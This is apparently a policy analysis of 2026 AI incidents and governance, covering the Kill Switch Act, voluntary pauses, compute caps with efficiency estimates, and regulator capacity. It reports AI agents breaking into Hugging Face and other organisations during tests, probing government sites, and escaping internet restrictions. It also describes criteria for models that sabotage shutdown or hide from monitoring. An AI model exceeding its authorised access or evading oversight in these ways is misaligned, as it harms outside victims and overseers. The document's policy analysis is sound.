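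The intruders reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. OpenAI said Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intruders, according to CFO Dive.

Hugging Face bore the cost of detecting the attack and cleaning up after it. OpenAI was not serving a customer at the time, and people who paid for ChatGPT lost nothing. A cautious buyer might have wondered whether the same agents would respect limits in its own network, but it had no loss to complain about. OpenAI lost mainly time. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) lists a two-week training pause and tighter security among the consequences.

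OpenAI did have a selfish reason to prevent the break-in, because a test tells a developer little if the agents can escape and look for the scoring rules. But that reason covers only part of the damage. If better isolation costs $2 million and prevents a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost the victim $30 million and the developer $20 million, then

Everyone together saves: 5% × $50 million = $2.5 million
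The developer saves: 5% × $20 million = $1 million

The developer would skip the precaution unless it expected to pay the victim's $30 million as well. Liability could work in a case like this, because Hugging Face knows who attacked it and can afford lawyers, and OpenAI can afford to pay. The attack is therefore good evidence that customers do not protect outsiders, but weaker evidence against Verdon's full position, which includes liability. A company can also take sensible precautions and still be unlucky.

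Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Again, the victims had not hired the models. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

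There is little sign that the breaches lost Anthropic any business. Kahn reported in mid-August that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes its stock market debut in November as record-breaking. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the breaches, but they clearly did not frighten away most customers or investors.

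OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, according to AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). The people who rely on such sites have even less influence over a developer than Hugging Face had. Someone whose health records are kept behind a Medicare portal has not agreed to take part in an AI company's training, and cannot move those records to a rival programme. OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models when it disclosed its agents' conduct. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause instead to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. In either case, the agents caused trouble before OpenAI had a finished product to sell.

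Buyers also learned about these incidents late. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had established that its agents were responsible. Anthropic's models first broke into another organisation more than three months before the public heard of it, so a customer choosing a supplier in May could not have known about the breach.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act misses the same cases

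A public rule can have the same blind spot. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, became closely associated with the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cited when they introduced the bill on 23 July. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the sponsors evidently had other dangers in mind when they wrote it.

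According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Act would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator offered it to outside users and earned at least $500 million a year from it. The department could intervene if such a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer had not intended. It could also intervene if unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. Anthropic's draft bill sets much higher thresholds for harm, at 50 casualties and $1 billion.

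Officials would have to match their order to the danger. They might tell the company to remove one ability, limit the number of users or return to an earlier model before demanding a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

However, the Act exempts structured testing and so may not cover the Hugging Face attack, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* observes. Anadolu Agency mentions two models in the attack and describes only one as still in internal testing, but the exemption would also cover a model already on sale if it did damage during a test.

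Safety testers deliberately provoke models into lying, resisting shutdown and attacking imitation targets. If every time they succeeded counted as an emergency, companies would have an incentive to test less, which is a good reason for some exemption. But lawmakers could limit the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. A model would then trigger the Act if it reached a real hospital, but not if it only attacked a copy of a hospital's network.

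The revenue requirement creates a similar gap. A developer could spend $1 billion training a model, use it only for its own research and earn nothing from it directly. The Act would not cover that model, however dangerous it was, until the developer had sold enough access to it.

Thierer doubts that the government could use the shutdown power quickly enough to stop an attack like this one, and the dates support him. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were probably responsible until about a week later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so an official would not have known which company to call during the attack. A shutdown power is more useful when a known model keeps causing harm, or when someone notices a model evading control before it has done much damage.

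The penalties might not always be high enough to make obeying cheaper than paying the fine, either. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day. If shutting down one model cost it half of that, paying the maximum fine would be about $69 million a day cheaper than obeying. Few executives would openly defy a federal order to save that money.

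### What developers have given up voluntarily

Some developers have slowed down without a law requiring it, but one has also abandoned a promise to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is what one would expect from the release race between two developers, since a developer has the most to lose by pausing when rivals are close behind.

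In June, Anthropic proposed a global agreement that would let developers slow down together. According to To Vima, it would include a way to check that competitors were complying. A joint pause would remove the disadvantage of waiting alone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one.

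He has so far been right about an agreement among all developers, but several companies slowed down on their own within months. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused more widely in September. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

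On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) that the time would go towards protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

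Six weeks is a lot to give up in this industry. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. This probably slows the company very little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting. The wait also allows as many as 26 generations of models a year, compared with four to six under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, so the company has not promised to keep any of them permanently.

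Nobody outside Anthropic can easily verify the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that the public did not see the original date or any independent record of which work uses a new model during the 14 days. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it published on 26 October, where it warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the article accepts that the company postponed something. But Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough to resume training.

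### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement, and The Straits Times reports that they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. A week earlier, they had fallen below their initial offering price of $83. Supporters of market-based alignment could take the rise as a sign that investors reward caution.

The timing makes it hard to tell. MSCI, a company whose share indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, and those funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay. In his essay, Amodei also asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to pay for testing and to wait between models. Anthropic had just raised a lot of money and could bear those costs more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up.

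At most, the rise suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. They might react very differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let OpenAI take Anthropic's largest customers.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He describes several ways this works. Other developers can copy safety techniques that one company publishes. Good practices attract skilled recruits, and the companies that lose those recruits take more interest in the same practices. A detailed public account of a model's risks also helps people outside the industry judge what developers are doing.

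He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it needs no central direction. The pressure comes mainly from employees and only sometimes from customers. This makes the mechanism better suited to the break-ins of 2026 than customer choice is. An engineer can see whether a company isolates its test agents properly, months before a customer could know, and can refuse to work there. But employees who own shares also gain when their company moves fast, which may make some of them more tolerant of risk.

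Access for outside evaluators is probably the best recent example. In September, Anthropic promised to let them work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI soon made the same promise, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. The companies have so far provided less access than they promised. Statements are even easier for competitors to match. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other developers to say the same, but Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement in the statement.

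Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic tries to set an example on safety by competing at the frontier, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it also gives a company the most influence over its rivals. Mowshowitz replies that a company can influence others from second place too, as Amodei himself says. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the "top" of the race towards better practices is far below what safety requires.

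Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz is about what makes AI safer. Amodei believes that careful engineering, with a moderate slowdown, can make the risks very small. If so, a company that spreads good engineering does a lot of good even if it brings powerful AI a little closer. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has shown this, and sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out if it were false. If researchers first have to discover how to control much more capable systems, they need time more than they need good practice with today's methods. A company that leaves them less time may then do more harm than its example does good.

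Mowshowitz also worries that what recruits tell employers may be unreliable evidence. Applicants to Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever safety practice the company is proud of, so rival companies may overestimate how many people the practice attracts. He expects the results to be good in most cases, since the rivals adopt the practice anyway. But they may drop it if they find out that few recruits care.

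Employees can also apply pressure by leaving. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has brought the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. This pressure may have encouraged the delay that Amodei announced eleven days later, although the company had already begun planning one. Departures can also weaken the pressure from within, because the people who stay are likely to be more comfortable with the company's speed.

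### Customers, reputation and the threat of a law

Ordinary commercial interest explains some of the restraint. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault that customers would have noticed and disliked. A model's weights are the developer's most valuable property, so it also has a commercial reason to protect them from theft. In both cases, outsiders benefit from something the developer had good reason to do for itself.

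Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is harder to explain this way. Many customers would have paid for a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and the people most at risk were those whose software had the weaknesses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic kept Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic withdrew its formal promise to pause in the same period. A company may therefore do more or less than its written commitments suggest.

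Concern for reputation could explain the delay, since a wave of attacks using Mythos would have badly damaged Anthropic. Fear of lawsuits or the sincere beliefs of the people in charge could also explain it, so outsiders cannot distinguish these motives by looking at one case. The motives differ in reliability, because liability lasts as long as the law does, while a company's convictions may change with its management.

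The threat of regulation could also explain the timing. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, when Congress seemed unlikely to regulate AI and the president opposed most restrictions. The longest list of voluntary steps came in late November, after Democrats had won control of both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and reports that several bills were circulating in Congress. A company that expects new rules can try to avoid them by showing that it regulates itself, or try to influence them by adopting the rules it prefers.

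But between February and November, models also became more capable, agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic became a public company. Any of these changes might have made Anthropic more careful even if Congress had shown no interest. OpenAI's first pause came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when managers had a practical reason to find out what had gone wrong before they continued.

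Even if developers were careful mainly because they feared regulation, this would not fully support either camp. Supporters of market-based alignment could not credit customers for that care. Supporters of regulation could credit public power, but no frontier licensing law was in force, and a threat that Congress never carried out would probably lose its effect. Amodei does not rely on any of these pressures alone. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

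Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival releases a much better model before then, Anthropic will have to choose between its safety work and its place in the market. Its decision will be better evidence of whether competition makes developers careful than the current delay, which investors hardly seemed to mind.

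## Whether a compute limit holds capability down

A legal cap on compute would spare Anthropic that choice, because its rivals would have to stop at the same number of operations. But each year developers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. A model trained at the limit in 2030 would be more capable than one trained at the same limit today, so a fixed cap would limit capability less each year.

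Effective compute measures this change. It equals training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data since a reference date. If the law allows C operations per model and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer at the limit has

effective compute = C × g^t

Take the ceiling of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty, and a model trained with 5 × 10^26, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025. The gap is 500 times. A developer that obeys the ceiling can match the larger model once g^t reaches 500, and the number of years this takes is

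t = ln 500 ÷ ln g

The answer is almost six years if g is 3 and a year and a half if g is 60. Researchers have published estimates of g at both ends of this range.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the lowest of the best-known estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They fitted a formula in which error falls as a model gets more parameters and training data, and both become more effective each year. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

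Other estimates are close. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for image recognition, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year. But the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

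Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. Single tests are a poor guide to long periods, because models soon get nearly every question right. The team, from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. Their formula is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

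Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

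e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20 times. The full range is 1 to 50. At 1 there is no gain, so the cap would never weaken.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He took a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and drew a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed to reach a given score falling by a factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most shows a factor of about 60.

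These lines range from a gain of 2 times a year to about 30,000, because a single unusual model can tilt a line with only a few points on it. When a critic suggested that two wasteful models explained the result, Scher left them out, and the average gain fell from 57 to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16. The critic also thought that newer models do better on such tests partly because their developers train with the tests in mind. Scher guesses that the true figure is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

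Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these studies and gives an estimate of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, but describes it as a guess that could easily change.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Years for a 10^24 model to match a 5 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Many tests on one scale | 6 | 3.5 |
| Best guess from a review of the studies | 10 | 2.7 |
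| Cheapest model at each score, median | 16 | 2.2 |
| Cheapest model at each score, weighted average | 60 | 1.5 |

### Catching up and breaking new ground

Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know the level can be reached, often know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The higher rates in the table therefore apply best to a capped developer trying to match a model from before the cap, and less well to one trying to surpass it, which would have no leader to follow.

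xAI's Grok 4, one of those runs of about 5 × 10^26 operations, scored 65 on the index in July 2025. Twelve weeks later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from China's DeepSeek, matched it with 3.8 × 10^24, less than a hundredth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly developers usually catch up using less compute. Still, DeepSeek's model exceeded the draft treaty's ceiling by less than a factor of four. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a developer could close that gap in about 15 months, so by now it could probably train an equally good model without breaking the treaty.

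A cap does more to slow progress at the frontier. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Freezing training compute would reduce this to about 0.3 units, a cut of a little under half, although given the uncertainty in k the cut could be as small as a tenth or as large as four-fifths.

If the cap rises by a factor of 1.58 a year, the same formula gives 0.168 × ln 1.58, or 0.08 units, from compute. Adding the 0.3 from efficiency brings the total to about 0.38, roughly two-thirds of the present pace. The formula can be checked against current growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, which would add 0.27 units from compute. With the 0.3 from efficiency, the total is 0.57, close to the 0.55 that the team observed.

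Compute may matter even more than this for frontier models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. Over the period, algorithms shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. The compute figure is a rough estimate because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model at the end of the period.

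They found much larger savings below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. A cap would therefore be fairly good at delaying abilities that no model has yet, such as doing all the work of an AI laboratory, but much worse at keeping existing abilities out of reach. If today's best models can already help someone make a pathogen, a fixed cap would probably delay much smaller models from doing so by a few years at most.

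One recent result looks better for supporters of a cap. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 operations, that score was 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. On four of six tests, this limit, estimated from one period's models, still held for the next period's, but in mathematics it kept rising.

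But most of those periods lasted only three months. A threefold gain per year is just a 1.3-fold gain in three months, which would hardly show in the scores. The result is therefore some evidence against a 60-fold gain per year on these tests, but very little against a threefold one. The models were also open ones that anyone can download, so the result provides no direct evidence about the methods that leading companies keep secret.

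### Whether the gains would continue under a cap

All these calculations assume that researchers would keep finding efficiencies at the same rate. Supporters of a cap reply that efficiency research needs compute too, so a cap should slow it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks this reply against past inventions. It lists 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation each took to develop. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or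 with only eight H100 chips.

Barnett works for MIRI, which wants a very low cap, so he had no obvious motive to find that caps alone would do little to slow this research. However, published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. The compute behind the more demanding inventions has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical invention of this kind will need 10^24 operations by 2028, and a strict limit on research would then matter more.

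If such a limit prevented half of all improvements, and all were equally valuable, a gain of 3 times a year would fall to 1.7 times, and the 500-fold gap would take about 11 years to close. But the limit would have to apply to research as a whole. A cap on each model would barely affect research, because a company with 500,000 H100 chips running at half speed performs about 2 × 10^25 operations a day, enough for 20 separate training runs at the treaty's ceiling.

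Supporters can argue more strongly that some inventions save more compute in larger models, so part of the measured gain may come from growing compute budgets and would stop if budgets stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models, whereas the 2024 estimate implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

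Most of the difference came from the Transformer, which was 6 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this advantage keeps growing with scale, it explains much of the progress that researchers had attributed to a stream of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor to get effective compute is correct only if the gain is the same at every scale.

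For models trained with around 10^23 operations, the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the 500-fold gap would take almost eight years to close. But they had to extrapolate a long way, because their largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations. They also did not test better training data, which may be the main source of recent progress. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year although training compute hardly grew, and it thinks better data is the more likely reason.

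A cap would probably slow efficiency research somewhat but not stop it. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that to restrain AI for more than a few months, a government would have to restrict some of the research itself. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a secret programme that recruited many of them might attract attention. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and interviews would achieve little once AI systems did the research.

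### Lowering the cap every year

A government could instead lower the cap as efficiency improves, and the draft treaty provides for a yearly review. If efficiency triples each year, a ceiling of 10^24 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 4 × 10^21 after five to keep effective compute constant. If efficiency improves 16-fold each year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 in two years.

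A single server with eight H100 chips can reach a limit of 4 × 10^21 operations in 12 days. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to monitor machines that a university department or a small company might own, and they would be more likely to miss a hidden one. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

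The problem with a high cap is that it allows more compute from the start. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations is twice the compute of the 5 × 10^26 model. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at his limit after three years would be equivalent to one trained with 2.7 × 10^28 operations today.

### Ways to gain ability without a bigger training run

A developer can also make a model more capable after pre-training, or get better results from the model it already has. The simplest way is to let the model compute for longer on each question. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 41 when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first, according to the discussion of Scher's post. In data from Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that set a record between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model.

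Longer reasoning costs more, but often not enough to deter anyone. Scher mentions a project in which language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation per answer by a factor of 10 if they use 10 to 100 times more in training. If the exchange works equally well in reverse, a developer under a cap could make up for a training run that was 10 to 100 times too small by using 10 times more computation on each answer. This must have a limit, since longer reasoning does not let a weak model solve every problem.

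Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can also raise capability. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that it could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they would not count post-training compute toward a limit. Under a cap that followed their advice, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher estimates of g already include some of these gains, so multiplying them by the post-training gain would count some of it twice.

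In the best-known example, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute for similar performance. A cap set just below GPT-4.5 might therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. However, Zhang and colleagues found that post-training helped a lot with mathematics and following instructions but added little on tests of knowledge.

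A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Training on artificial text has similar effects and may explain why Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft's models about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that distillation and better algorithms let models improve without crossing a compute threshold.

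The usual count understates the compute behind distillation because it leaves out what was used to train the teacher. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, which would put any student of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model over a 10^24 FLOP cap. Officials would then have to prove which model was the teacher, which is hard when the internet is full of AI-written text. Distillation can bring a small model close to its teacher but cannot produce a model better than the best teacher, so its importance would fade if every country obeyed the cap.

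Many copies of a model can work together on a large task. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. If each copy needed eight chips, a company with 100,000 could run 12,500 copies at once. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, even though their developer had tried to keep them apart. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a thousand may all fail at the same step. But some dangerous work, such as searching a million files for security flaws, is easy to divide among copies.

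Training across many sites differs from these methods in that a cap on operations per model still applies, but inspectors may not notice the chips. MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of up to about 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If linked with no loss of speed, 63 clusters of that size could perform 10^25 operations, ten times the agreement's limit, in under eight months.

In practice, slow connections waste much of that speed, and the public examples are small. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. Training used about 1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 operations, well below the treaty's ceiling. A secret project would also have to hide its network traffic. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, and using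 intelligence agencies to find hidden sites.

### What a limit on a whole company would change

A limit on the compute that a company may use for research would restrict some of these methods, as the table shows.

| Method | Under a cap on each model | Under a limit on a company's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Unrestricted | Slower, especially where ideas need large tests |
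| More computation per answer | Unrestricted | Restricted for the company's own research, unrestricted for customers |
| Post-training | Restricted only if the cap counts it | Restricted, because it uses research compute |
| Distillation | Restricted only if the teacher's compute counts | Partly restricted, because it needs little compute |
| Many cooperating copies | Unrestricted | Restricted inside the company, unrestricted for customers |
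| Secret training at many sites | Illegal but hard to detect | Illegal but hard to detect |

The plan by Lifland and colleagues would leave at most 5% of a company's compute for private research and training. For a company with 500,000 H100 chips, 5% would still be about 10^24 operations a day, enough to repeat all the experiments behind the Transformer more than 25,000 times. The rule would therefore prevent frequent large training runs but allow most small experiments.

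The customers' share is another gap, because a company that has to sell 70% of its compute could sell some of it to a separate firm that uses AI agents to do AI research. Auditors would have to look at what the customers were doing, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. They would face the same problem if companies were instead allowed to use only older models for AI research. That rule seems to require auditors to recognise when someone is using AI to automate research, which Lifland and colleagues say they would also have to do under their risk limit.

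Aguirre's limit on operations per second would directly restrict long reasoning and large groups of copies, but he sets it high enough to allow all 12,500 copies in the example.

### Developers the cap does not reach

A national cap also does not bind developers abroad, some of whom were only months behind in 2025. DeepSeek matched Grok 4's score in twelve weeks, and Epoch AI cites an earlier case in which DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Test scores may understate the real delay, because followers can train for well-known tests more easily than for unfamiliar work.

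Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to hold back the Chinese developers who copy American work. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese developer is six months behind and both sides are improving at the same steady rate. If American progress stopped and the Chinese developer continued at full speed, it would catch up in six months. If half its progress had come from copying and that help stopped immediately, it would need a year.

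However, the help would not stop immediately. The Chinese developer could keep learning from American models until its own were as good. The claim by Lifland and colleagues is therefore most convincing about what happens after that, when a developer used to following would have to make advances on its own. It is less reassuring to someone worried about China taking the lead in the first place.

The supply of chips may matter more. If Mertens and colleagues are right that compute drives progress at the frontier, a country with few advanced chips will find it hard to move ahead, however well it copies others. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. Export controls could then allow the United States to slow down, as Amodei hopes. But Barnett thinks that rival states already have enough hardware for efficiency research, so controls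 would do more to prevent very large training runs than to stop rivals from learning how to get by with smaller ones.

Open weights make a national cap even harder to maintain. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a Chinese developer published a model trained with ten times the American limit, people in the United States could download and run it unless the law also banned possession, as the draft treaty would. The cap would then forbid American companies to build models that their customers could get for free, and the companies would ask Congress to raise it.

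An international cap would remove that complaint if the large AI powers joined. Each government would still need proof that the others had no hidden chips, including at military sites that none of them likes to open to inspectors. Barnett adds that states which expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, so announcing a cap years in advance could leave inspectors with more hidden chips to find.

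## Whether regulators do better than the market

Caps, licences and approved auditors rely on officials who know enough to use them well and won't use them for other purposes. People who favour markets doubt that officials meet either condition. They say that regulators know less than the companies they supervise, rules come too late, the biggest firms shape the rules, and central power over AI is itself a danger. Until recently, most of the evidence came from other industries. Governments began to use real powers over frontier models in 2026, but the record is only a few months long.

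### What officials can find out

A regulator that relies on companies to volunteer access to their models will learn least about the companies least willing to cooperate. By May 2026, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, while OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. Among European authorities, only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

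Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand technical documents and run its own evaluations. It is also building secure test environments so it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

Even with these powers, the Commission has missed things. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some of the summer's break-ins from the press. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture. She also said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Developers know far more than officials about how they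 trained their models, but Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

Government testers can also find faults that developers have missed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute. Neither report lists any found by the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has about a sixth of the British institute's funding and less than a third of its staff.

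CAISI has some of the best technical experts in Washington, but no company or federal agency has to follow their advice. In April, the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The American government has people who understand frontier models but often makes decisions without them.

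### Slow laws

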